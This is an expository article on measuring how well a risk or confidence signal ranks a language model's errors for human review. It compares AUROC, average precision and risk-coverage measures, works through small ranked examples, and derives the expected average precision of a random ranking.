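# Measuring how well a risk signal ranks a model's errors: average precision, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and chance baselines

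## Risk signals, errors and rankings

A risk signal is a score for each output of a model, where a higher score means that the output is more likely to be wrong. A language model can produce far more text than anyone has time to read, so a reviewer checks the outputs with the highest scores and lets the others through. The score can come from, for example, the confidence the model states with its answer, the probability it gave to its own words, the disagreement among several attempts at the same question, or a second model acting as judge. A confidence score can be used as a risk signal by reversing its sign.

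How much a risk signal helps depends mostly on how it orders the outputs. Reviewing a few outputs from the top of the list removes most of the errors if they are concentrated there, but works no better than picking outputs at random if the errors are scattered throughout. Several statistics measure the quality of this order, including AUROC, average precision and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Their values are hard to interpret without knowing what a random order would score.

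### An agent that audits patient records

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case. A language-model agent reads a hospital patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical standard and return one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage. The verdict stands if the confidence reaches a threshold; otherwise, the case goes to a clinician.

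Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, choosing each system's threshold on half of the cases and testing it on the other half. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To establish with 95% confidence that agent and clinicians together got at least 76% right, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. The team attributed the gap to the confidence scores, which separated right verdicts from wrong ones better in Sonnet 5. Both review percentages depend on the team's assumption that review settles 90% of cases correctly, since no clinicians reviewed cases in the study.

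### Two uses of one list

A threshold splits a ranked list in two, and people set it for different reasons. A hospital that can check only 50 verdicts a week has a review budget, and it wants those 50 to contain as many errors as possible. Another hospital may want to accept as many verdicts as it can without review while keeping their error rate below some limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two formal versions of the problem. The first maximises the share of outputs accepted at a fixed error rate among them, and the second minimises that error rate when the share accepted is fixed. The second version is equivalent to the review-budget problem, because when the number of outputs to review is fixed, letting the fewest errors through means catching the most.

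An error, which some authors call a failure, is an output that disagrees with a reference label. Errors are coded as 1 and correct outputs as 0. Evaluators have to choose what counts as an error. In a robustness check, for example, Chatrath and colleagues also counted a correct verdict as a failure if the agent had reached it through a seriously defective process. The choice is harder for free-form text, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that forcing a long answer into "right" or "wrong" loses detail.

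Among N outputs with R errors, the base rate is r = R/N. Suppose reviewers start with the riskiest output, check the first k, and find E errors. Then:

- Precision is E/k, the share of reviewed outputs that are errors.
- Recall is E/R, the share of all errors that the reviewers caught.
- Coverage is (N − k)/N, the share of outputs accepted without review.
- Selective risk is (R − E)/(N − k), the error rate among the accepted outputs.

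Precision and recall describe the top of the list, while coverage and selective risk describe the outputs below the cut. The example used throughout has ten outputs, two of which are errors, so the base rate is 0.2. Counting from the riskiest output, ranking A has the errors at places 1 and 8, and ranking B has them at places 3 and 4.

| Outputs reviewed | Ranking | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Selective risk |
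|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 4 | B | 2/4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

A is better for a reviewer with time to check two outputs, and B is better for a reviewer with time to check four. Any single number for a whole ranking therefore has to combine many cut-offs, and the measures differ in how they combine them. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each error, while AURC averages the selective risk over all coverages.

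These numbers can be compared with those of two reference rankings, one random and one oracle. In a random ranking, every order of the outputs is equally likely. At any cutoff, its expected precision and expected selective risk both equal the base rate, and its expected recall equals k/N. Two random picks from the ten outputs would catch 0.4 errors on average, so ranking B does worse than chance at that budget. A measure's chance baseline is the average value of that measure for a random ranking. The oracle ranking is the best possible order, with every error above every correct output. In the example, it puts the two errors in places 1 and 2. The oracle changes only the order of the outputs, so a single check would still miss one of the two errors.

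### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors above the cut-off against the share of correct outputs above it, as the cut-off moves down the list. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct output.

The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. In ranking A, the error at place 1 is above all eight correct outputs, and the error at place 8 is above only the two at places 9 and 10. So 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.625. In ranking B, each error is above the six correct outputs at places 5 to 10, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Some papers, such as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), instead measure how often the correct answer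 has the higher confidence, which gives the same number.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area to radiologists in these terms. One reader rated 109 CT images, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Each image from a diseased patient is paired with each image from a patient without disease. A pair scores 1 if the diseased patient's image has the higher rating, one half if the ratings tie, and 0 otherwise. The scores of the 2,958 pairs add up to 2,642, and dividing this total by the number of pairs gives an area of 0.893. Hanley and McNeil credit Green and Swets with the probability interpretation, and Bamber with the link to the Wilcoxon statistic, a standard test of whether values in one group tend to exceed those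 in another.

A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, and the oracle scores 1. The random baseline is 0.5 because reversing a ranking puts every correctly ordered pair in the wrong order and vice versa, so a ranking that scored 0.7 scores 0.3 when reversed. Each ranking and its reverse therefore average 0.5, and so does the full set of rankings.

In the clinical audit, Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.681 and GPT-5.4's had 0.601. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were only weakly correlated (−0.12), and the system with the best AUROC (Qwen-3.7-Plus, at 0.711) was among the least accurate. A better AUROC did not always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both 66.4% accurate, and Qwen ranked its errors better, yet 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. This happened because a threshold can only fall between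 two confidence values that a model actually states. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 percentage points, which added a great deal of review.

### Ranking and calibration

Calibration is different from ranking. A confidence score is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

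A signal can be well calibrated but rank errors poorly, or the reverse. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but every pair of answers ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. The reverse would happen in the running example if the eight correct outputs had a confidence of 0.99 and the two errors had 0.98. These scores are far too high, since a fifth of the answers are wrong, but they rank the outputs as well as the oracle does. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing which answers to accept.

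Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves their ranking unchanged. *proxymate* (2026) gives the short proof for AUROC: if h is strictly increasing, one score exceeds another exactly when h of the first exceeds h of the second, so every pair keeps its order and AUROC stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) mentions temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a model's confidence, as one such transformation. Rounding confidences to the nearest 10% is not strictly increasing because it merges different scores into ties, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that AUROC can then change. The same function must also apply to every score, because recalibrating two models separately and then pooling their outputs can change the ranking.

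Recalibration therefore cannot fix a signal that ranks badly. *proxymate* recommends replacing the signal, by retraining or with new inputs, because adjusting the numbers cannot restore the missing information. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at AUROCs of 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for factual question-answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

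Some researchers think AUROC is a poor test because it ignores the actual values of the scores. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) argues that an autonomous system needs a confidence that matches the true probability of being right, and AUROC cannot detect whether it does. With calibrated scores, accepting only answers scored 0.8 or above keeps the expected error rate among them to 20% at most, and nobody has to label any answers to set the threshold. But where labelled past cases exist, one can set the threshold by counting errors in them, as Chatrath and colleagues did, and then only the order of the scores matters. Ranking is therefore the more basic requirement for deciding what to review, at least while new cases resemble the old ones. Calibration becomes essential when a decision uses the probability itself, for example to weigh the expected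 cost of a mistake against the cost of a check.

### Origins

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed character recognition by a machine that can reject a character instead of identifying it. The paper is reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). One use was reading numerals in magnetic ink on bank cheques, where poor printing could make a character ambiguous. Chow treated an undetected misreading as much worse than a rejection and looked for the rule with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. The best rule accepts the most probable character if its probability, given the signal, reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) characterises a recognition system's performance by the whole trade-off between errors and rejections.

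*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" for this practice and studied it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to deep learning. By then, several research communities were working on much the same problem under different names. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) identified four such communities, each with its own metrics and baselines, and observed that all of them wanted to filter out wrong predictions by ranking confidence scores.

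Average precision comes from document search, where it is higher when a search engine places relevant documents earlier in its list. It can score a risk signal in the same way, with errors in place of relevant documents. Thompson (2008), in *Looking back*, describes a 1960 article by Maron and Kuhns as perhaps the first paper on ranked retrieval. The probability ranking principle, which was developed later, holds that a search system does best when it lists documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that this principle needs assumptions, and that the main difficulty is that it treats each document independently of the rest. Error review can have the same problem. If ten outputs repeat one false statement, a reviewer who checks the first also learns about the other nine. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009),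 in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, transform their scores freely because only the order of documents matters to them, but they concede that some filtering tasks need an explicit probability.

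## Average precision: what it rewards

Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at each error, counting from the riskiest output. If the first error is at place k₁, the second at k₂ and so on, then

AP = (1/k₁ + 2/k₂ + … + R/k_R) / R

In the running example, ranking A has its errors at places 1 and 8, so its AP is (1/1 + 2/8)/2 = 0.625. Ranking B has them at places 3 and 4, so its AP is (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.417. The oracle ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of a long list scores about the base rate on average. AP puts A ahead of B, but AUROC puts B ahead, with 0.75 for B and 0.625 for A.

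AP summarises the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the list. Recall rises by 1/R each time the cut-off passes an error and otherwise stays the same. In ranking A, recall jumps to 0.5 at place 1, where precision is 1. Precision then falls to 1/7 over the next six places while recall stays at 0.5. At place 8, recall reaches 1 and precision is 0.25. AP adds up the areas of one rectangle per error, each as wide as the step in recall and as tall as the precision at that point, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. AP is one way to compute the area under the curve, which many papers call AUPRC or AUPR. Programs that join the points differently can return a different area.

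Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Is the new model better?*, interpret AP as the expected precision at the score of a randomly chosen positive case. In error review, if we pick one of the errors at random and check every output from the top of the list down to it, AP is the expected share of those outputs that are errors.

### Errors or successes as the positive class

Precision and recall need a positive class, the kind of output the list is supposed to find. For a reviewer looking for mistakes, the positives are the errors. A paper about confidence scores may instead rank outputs from most to least confident and count the correct ones as positives. AUROC is the same either way, but AP changes. With correct outputs as positives, ranking A scores 0.876 and ranking B scores 0.947. B moves ahead because its six safest outputs are all correct, whereas A's third-safest output is an error.

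Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, reported both versions. Their confidence score was the probability that a classifier gave to its chosen label, and they tested how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. These are their results for three sets of images, in percent, with the score of a random ranking in brackets:

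| Test set | Error rate | AUROC | Area, successes positive | Area, errors positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69 | 97 (50) | 100 (98) | 48 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 4.96 | 93 (50) | 100 (95) | 43 (5) |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7 | 87 (50) | 96 (79) | 62 (21) |

The success version looks excellent on CIFAR-10, but at a 5% error rate it would look good for any signal. If five of 100 outputs are errors, a random order has a success AP of about 0.95. The worst order, in which the model is most confident about its five errors, still scores 0.85 because the 95 correct outputs that follow soon outnumber them. Every signal therefore scores between 0.85 and 1. With errors as positives, scores range from 0.03 for the worst order to 1 for the oracle, which makes it much easier to tell a useful signal from a useless one.

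When errors are the positive class, average precision (AP) tends to be higher on test sets with more errors. Of the three image sets, CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC but the highest area under the precision-recall curve for errors, partly because one answer in five is wrong there. So an AP of 0.62 on one test set and 0.43 on another doesn't show that the first signal is better.

Recent papers mostly state which class they treat as positive. *STEP* (2026), which predicts whether a language model's answer is correct, reports the area under the precision-recall curve both with correct answers as positives and with errors as positives. It describes the second as particularly informative because errors are the minority (its models answer 60% to 90% of questions correctly). *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) treats wrong predictions as positives when it scores the uncertainty of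 a tumour classifier, and gives the error rate as the baseline for AP. An "AUPR" in a results table is almost impossible to interpret if the table gives neither the positive class nor the error rate.

### The weight of a false alarm

A false alarm is a correct output that falls above the cut-off, so that a reviewer checks it for nothing. AUROC and AP both fall as false alarms pile up above the errors. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out how the two measures differ in counting them. Let t be the risk score of a randomly chosen error. Write FPR(t) for the false-positive rate, the share of all correct outputs that score above t, and F(t) for the share of all outputs that score above t. Their first theorem states that

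AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − r) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

where E is the average over errors. AUROC gives every false alarm the same weight. The precision-recall area divides by the share of outputs flagged at that threshold, so a false alarm near the top, where few outputs have been flagged, costs much more than one further down.

AUROC and AP both depend on how many correct outputs rank above each error. For an error at place k, AUROC divides that number by N − R, the total number of correct outputs, and AP divides it by k. Each measure is 1 minus the mean of its fractions over all errors.

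| Ranking | False alarms above each error | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 6 | 1 − (0/8 + 6/8)/2 = 0.625 | 1 − (0/1 + 6/8)/2 = 0.625 |
| B | 2 and 2 | 1 − (2/8 + 2/8)/2 = 0.75 | 1 − (2/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.417 |

B has a higher AUROC than A because it has fewer false alarms ranked above errors, four against six when they are counted separately for each error. But B's false alarms occupy the first two places, where they lower AP more. Each subtracts 1/3 from a perfect precision of 1 at the first error and 1/4 at the second, compared with 1/8 for each of A's.

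The second theorem in McDermott and colleagues concerns the smallest possible correction to a ranking, which is to swap an error with the correct output directly above it. Each swap puts one more pair in the right order, so it raises AUROC by 1/(R × (N − R)) wherever in the ranking it happens. According to the theorem, the precision-recall area rises more when the swap is nearer the top.

A list of ten outputs with errors at places 3 and 8 shows the effect:

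| Swap | Errors now at | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.292 |
| Places 2 and 3 | 2 and 8 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| Places 7 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 0.5625 | 0.310 |

The upper swap adds 0.083 to AP and the lower one adds 0.018. A second upward step, from place 2 to place 1, would add another 0.25. When there are few errors, a large part of the score can therefore depend on the first few outputs.

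For AP as evaluators usually compute it, the theorem describes a strong tendency with some exceptions. The proof treats the flagged share as fixed, although moving an error up the list changes that share. Moving an error from place k + 1 to place k, by swapping it with a correct output, adds exactly j/(R × k × (k + 1)), where j is the number of errors from the top down to place k + 1. The gain shrinks as k grows but increases with j. With errors at places 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 of ten, swapping the last two outputs adds 0.011, while swapping places 4 and 5 adds only 0.010. Such exceptions require the number of errors to grow faster than roughly the square of the depth in the list, which seldom happens with a useful signal.

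### Are rare errors a reason to prefer AP?

Common advice is to use AP instead of AUROC whenever the positive class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual reason, which is that the false-positive rate divides false alarms by the total number of negatives. When negatives are plentiful, many false alarms can still give a low rate, and AUROC can look deceptively good.

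The advice is at its most convincing when reviewers will see only the top of the list. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.8. One has "good early retrieval", with many positives at the very top. The other has "poor early retrieval": it lets negatives into the top places but leaves few positives near the bottom. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the score distributions in the simulation imply these workloads:

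| Share of positives to find | Cases to review, good early retrieval | Cases to review, poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 360 |
| 50% | 1,125 | 2,091 |
| 90% | 7,461 | 5,277 |

A team with time for a few hundred checks would do far better with the first classifier. The area under the precision-recall curve is higher for that classifier, but AUROC doesn't reflect its advantage. A team that has to find nearly all the positives would want the second classifier, as the last row shows.

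Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same kind of disagreement when they tested real tools for finding microRNA genes on a set of 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. It could find a quarter of the genes with a precision of about a quarter, while the other tools had very low precision at every level of recall.

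Zhou and colleagues compared two models that predict ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer, using 875 patients, of whom 50 had the condition. A model based on the prescribed radiation dose had an AUROC of 0.96 and an AP of 0.46. A costlier model based on the estimated dose to the ovaries had an AUROC of 0.94 and an AP of 0.68. The first model put 13 patients in its highest risk group, and 6 of them had ovarian failure. The second put 37 there, and 30 did. Both groups use a cutoff of 50% predicted probability, so they differ in size and the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the first model would match 30 out of 37 only if the next 24 patients on its list all had ovarian failure. AP was the better guide for picking out high-risk patients, since AUROC slightly favored the first model.

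Reviewing a model's outputs is often a job of this kind. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by their risk of error. A panel of language models, standing in for human judges, found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest items but in only 4.6% of a sample from the next risk band. The ranking is most useful at the very top, where AP is most sensitive. However, reviewing the riskiest 20% of the whole corpus would catch an estimated 40.0% of the major errors, and reviewing 40% would catch an estimated 63.2%, so the order further down would matter a great deal to a publisher who wanted a clean text.

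#### The case against the rule

None of these examples shows that rarity itself is the reason to choose AP. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how the ranking will be used. In their formulas, the weight on a false alarm depends on how many outputs score above the threshold, and it does not single out the minority class. When misses do great harm, as in early cancer screening, the mistakes that matter most are positives with low scores, which AP weights least. They recommend AUROC for that case, and for comparing models when nobody yet knows how they will be used. They recommend AP where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not at stake, for example when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests.

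Rarity does affect how far the two measures diverge. Zhou and colleagues showed that the difference between two models in either AUROC or AP is a weighted average of the same quantity, the change in how well the scores separate positives from negatives at each level of risk. The weights are equal for AUROC, but for AP they rise towards the top of the list, and more steeply as positives become rarer. In one of their constructed examples, with 5% positives, one score was better by 0.007 in AUROC and the other was better by 0.096 in AP. So the choice of measure matters more when errors are rare, but someone who cares about the bottom of the list then has even less reason to choose AP.

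The complaint that class imbalance inflates AUROC is weaker. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, keeping each class's score distribution fixed. AUROC stayed the same, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell sharply as positives became rarer. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, likewise see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. In their view, AUPRC tends to be lower under imbalance because it measures something different.

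That defence holds only if the extra negatives resemble the old ones, and often they don't. Suppose an evaluator adds 90 very easy questions to the running example, and the model answers them all correctly with high confidence. They go to the bottom of ranking A, below both errors. Its AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.969, while its AP stays at 0.625 and a reviewer starting from the top sees the same outputs in the same order. The new AUROC is correct, since the signal does separate the errors from the easy questions, but it gives little information about the hard ones. Cases like this probably explain much of the distrust of AUROC. A better test set may help as much as a different measure.

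AP has the opposite problem: it changes with the base rate even when the signal separates errors from correct outputs equally well. In a simulation by Saito and Rehmsmeier, the classifier with poor early retrieval had a precision of about 75% at 50% recall when the classes were equal in size, and about 25% when there were ten negatives per positive. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tries to detect wrong tool calls from a language model's internal states, therefore uses AUROC to compare models with different error rates and divides AUPR by the base rate. Richardson and colleagues tried this division and found that it doesn't remove the dependence on the base rate. One reason is that the highest possible ratio is 1/r, which is 5 at a base rate of 20% and 50 at 2%.

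Partial AUROC is another way to measure performance at the top of the list. Richardson and colleagues computed the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is at most 0.1. It distinguished a classifier with good early retrieval from one with poor early retrieval and still did not change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that the cut-off for the partial area is not based on the consequences of a decision. They criticize AUPRC on similar grounds, for mixing the quality of the ranking with an unstated view of how much mistakes matter. They recommend reporting AUROC together with a separate measure of clinical utility. For error review with a known budget, the counterpart would be AUROC plus the number of errors caught within that budget.

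Despite these objections, the rule is widespread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, using language models for part of the screening and checking the results by hand. They found 424 that repeat some version of the rule. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. According to Richardson and colleagues, this rule about which area to report began as an aside about how to read a curve. Davis and Goadrich wrote in a 2006 paper that ROC curves can look too optimistic when the classes are very unequal.

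*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on screening for a rare heart condition, selects its models by AP and also reports AUROC. It justifies AP partly because positives are scarce and partly because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. The second reason is better because it would apply at any base rate.

### Subgroups with more errors

When the outputs come from groups with different base rates, members of the group with the higher rate tend to fill the top of the list. Because AP emphasizes the top, improvements within that group raise it the most. McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting case in their third theorem. If the scores are perfectly calibrated for one of two groups and positives in that group become ever rarer, the probability that the most valuable single swap involves only members of the other group approaches 1.

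They illustrated this with simulated groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. Starting from an AUROC of about 0.85, they improved the ranking step by step, choosing each step to raise either AUROC or the precision-recall area. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally, while choosing by the precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives. In one version, the program always repaired the highest-ranked misordered pair, so the result follows almost directly from the theory. In a second, more informative version, the program randomly shuffled nearby scores several times at each step and kept the best result. Selecting by the precision-recall area then made the ranking within the low-rate group worse than at the start. These simulations were small, however. The second version had 100 cases per group, so the low-rate group had only about one positive.

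The evidence from real data is weaker. The team trained many models on four standard datasets, which cover income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and deaths in intensive care. They split each dataset by sex and by race, and tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC favoured the group with more positives more than models with a high overall AUROC did. The results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, such as the intensive care death rates of 12.5% and 11.9% for the two sexes. When the rates were further apart, AUPRC did favour the group with more positives. The largest gap in base rates was between 30.1% and 10.7%, a ratio of about 3, compared with 5 in the simulations. AUPRC tended to favour the group with more positives more strongly as the ratio of the base rates grew (a rank correlation of 0.905), which fits the theory, but there were only eight comparisons.

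For a risk signal, the groups could be languages. If a model is wrong on 20% of its answers in Swahili and 2% in English, the pooled AP will mostly reflect how well the signal orders the Swahili answers. A reviewer who only wants to catch as many errors as possible may not mind, since most of the errors are in Swahili. But a team choosing between signals by pooled AP could pick one that is nearly useless for English and not notice unless it also computes AP for each language.

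## The average precision of a random ranking

The base rate closely approximates a random ranking's AP only when the list is long. On a short list, a random ranking scores noticeably higher on average, so a signal can beat the base rate and still be no better than chance. In the running example, where the base rate is 0.2, AP averages 0.371 over all possible orders.

### Why the base rate is only approximate

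The usual baseline is the area under a random ranking's precision-recall curve. The ranking's expected precision equals the base rate at every cut-off, so the curve should be a flat line at that height, and the area under it should also equal the base rate. *CoCoScore*, a 2019 paper on text mining, gives this baseline, as do many other papers.

Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed with a small example that this is not quite right. Suppose that two of five outputs are errors, so that the base rate is 0.40. There are ten ways to place the errors, all equally likely in a random ranking:

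| Places of the two errors | AP |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.45 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.37 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.593 |

A random ranking's AP can rise much further above the base rate than it can fall below it. The best order scores 0.60 above the base rate, and the worst scores 0.07 below it.

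The flat-line argument fails because AP uses precision only at the places that hold an error. At place 1, precision is 1 if the output is an error and 0 if it is not, which averages 0.40 over the ten orders, but AP includes only the 1s. The effect is weaker further down the list, because an error at place k adds only 1/k to the precision there.

### The exact value

For each place k, let I_k be 1 if the output there is an error and 0 otherwise. Precision at place k is (I_1 + … + I_k)/k, and it counts towards AP only if I_k is 1. So

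AP = (1/R) × Σ I_k × (I_1 + … + I_k) / k

where the sum runs over all N places. Multiplying out the bracket gives two kinds of product. I_k × I_k is the same as I_k, and its expected value is R/N, the chance that place k holds an error. For an earlier place j, I_j × I_k is 1 only if both places hold errors. The chance of that is R/N × (R − 1)/(N − 1), since one error is already at place k and R − 1 errors remain for the other N − 1 places. Place k has k − 1 earlier places, so

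E[AP] = (1/R) × Σ (1/k) × [R/N + (k − 1) × R(R − 1)/(N(N − 1))]

Write H_N for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The terms 1/k add up to H_N and the terms (k − 1)/k add up to N − H_N. Cancelling R and rearranging gives

E[AP] = R/N + (N − R)(H_N − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The first term is the base rate, and the second is the increase from relevant items that land near the top by chance. For Bestgen's five items, H_5 is 2.283, so the second term is 3 × 1.283/20 = 0.1925 and the total is 0.5925. For ten items with four relevant, the formula gives 0.5286, which matches the output of Bestgen's program.

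Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already announced a closed expression for this value. Bestgen instead calculated the probability that the first, second and each later relevant item falls at each possible rank. For 100 items with 10 relevant, this reduced the calculation from more than 17 trillion orderings to 910 terms, but a list of 10,000 items with 4,000 relevant still took over two minutes. The closed form requires only a single sum and is a special case of a result by Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, who also derived the variance needed to test a score against chance.

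| Outputs | Errors | Base rate | Expected AP of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.371 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.529 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.110 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Ranking B in the running example has an AP of 0.417. That is twice the base rate but barely above the chance level of 0.371, and 14 of the 45 possible orders score at least as high.

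Bestgen found that the gap between the exact value and the base rate is below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items, whatever the share of relevant items, and considers the base rate an excellent approximation at those sizes. This is reasonable when errors are common but can mislead when they are rare. With six errors among 600 outputs, the base rate is 0.01 and the gap is just under 0.01, so a random ranking's expected score is about double the base rate. As a proportion of the base rate, the gap is roughly (1 − r)(H_N − 1)/R, so it depends mostly on the number of errors. A list of 10,000 outputs needs about 87 errors before the gap falls to a tenth of the base rate. The exact value takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

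#### AP over the top of the list

Some evaluators compute AP over the first k places only, which suits a reviewer who will never look further. Errors below the cut-off then contribute nothing, and the chance level changes again. Manzhos and colleagues give it as

E[AP@k] = R/(N × min(k, R)) × [k(R − 1)/(N − 1) + H_k(N − R)/(N − 1)]

which reduces to the earlier formula when k equals N. With 10 errors among 50 outputs and a cut-off at 20, a random ranking scores 0.132 on average, well below the base rate of 0.20. With two errors it scores 0.079, well above the base rate of 0.04. Both figures divide by the number of errors, as min(k, R) requires when there are fewer errors than places. Some definitions divide by k instead, which would lower the chance level for two errors to 0.008. A reader therefore needs to know the divisor before judging such a score.

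### How the base rate moves AP

A short formula shows how far AP can move with the base rate when the signal itself stays the same. With TPR for recall and FPR for the false-positive rate,

precision = r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

If a signal flags 60% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, its precision depends on how common errors are. When 200 of 1,000 outputs are errors, it flags 120 errors and 80 correct outputs, so its precision is 0.60. When only 20 are errors, it flags 12 errors and 98 correct outputs, so its precision is 0.11. If a team cuts its model's errors to a tenth, the AP of its risk signal could therefore fall sharply, even though the signal still flags the same shares of errors and correct outputs.

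Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested this relationship on a simple simulated classification problem. Williams measured the precision-recall curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives and used the formula to predict the curve for one positive per ten negatives. The prediction agreed well with a curve measured on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

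The same difficulty arises when monitoring a system over time. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) plots the area under a fraud detector's precision-recall curve next to the share of transactions that were fraudulent. Both fell over time, so it was impossible to tell from the area alone whether the detector had become worse or the drop came only from fraud becoming rarer.

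#### The lowest possible score

The base rate also sets a floor under the precision-recall area. The worst possible ranking puts every correct output above every error. By the time a reviewer has found a share x of the errors, all the correct outputs are above the cut-off too, and precision is rx/(1 − r + rx). Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, integrated this curve over x from 0 to 1 and obtained the smallest possible area:

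minimum area = 1 + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r) / r

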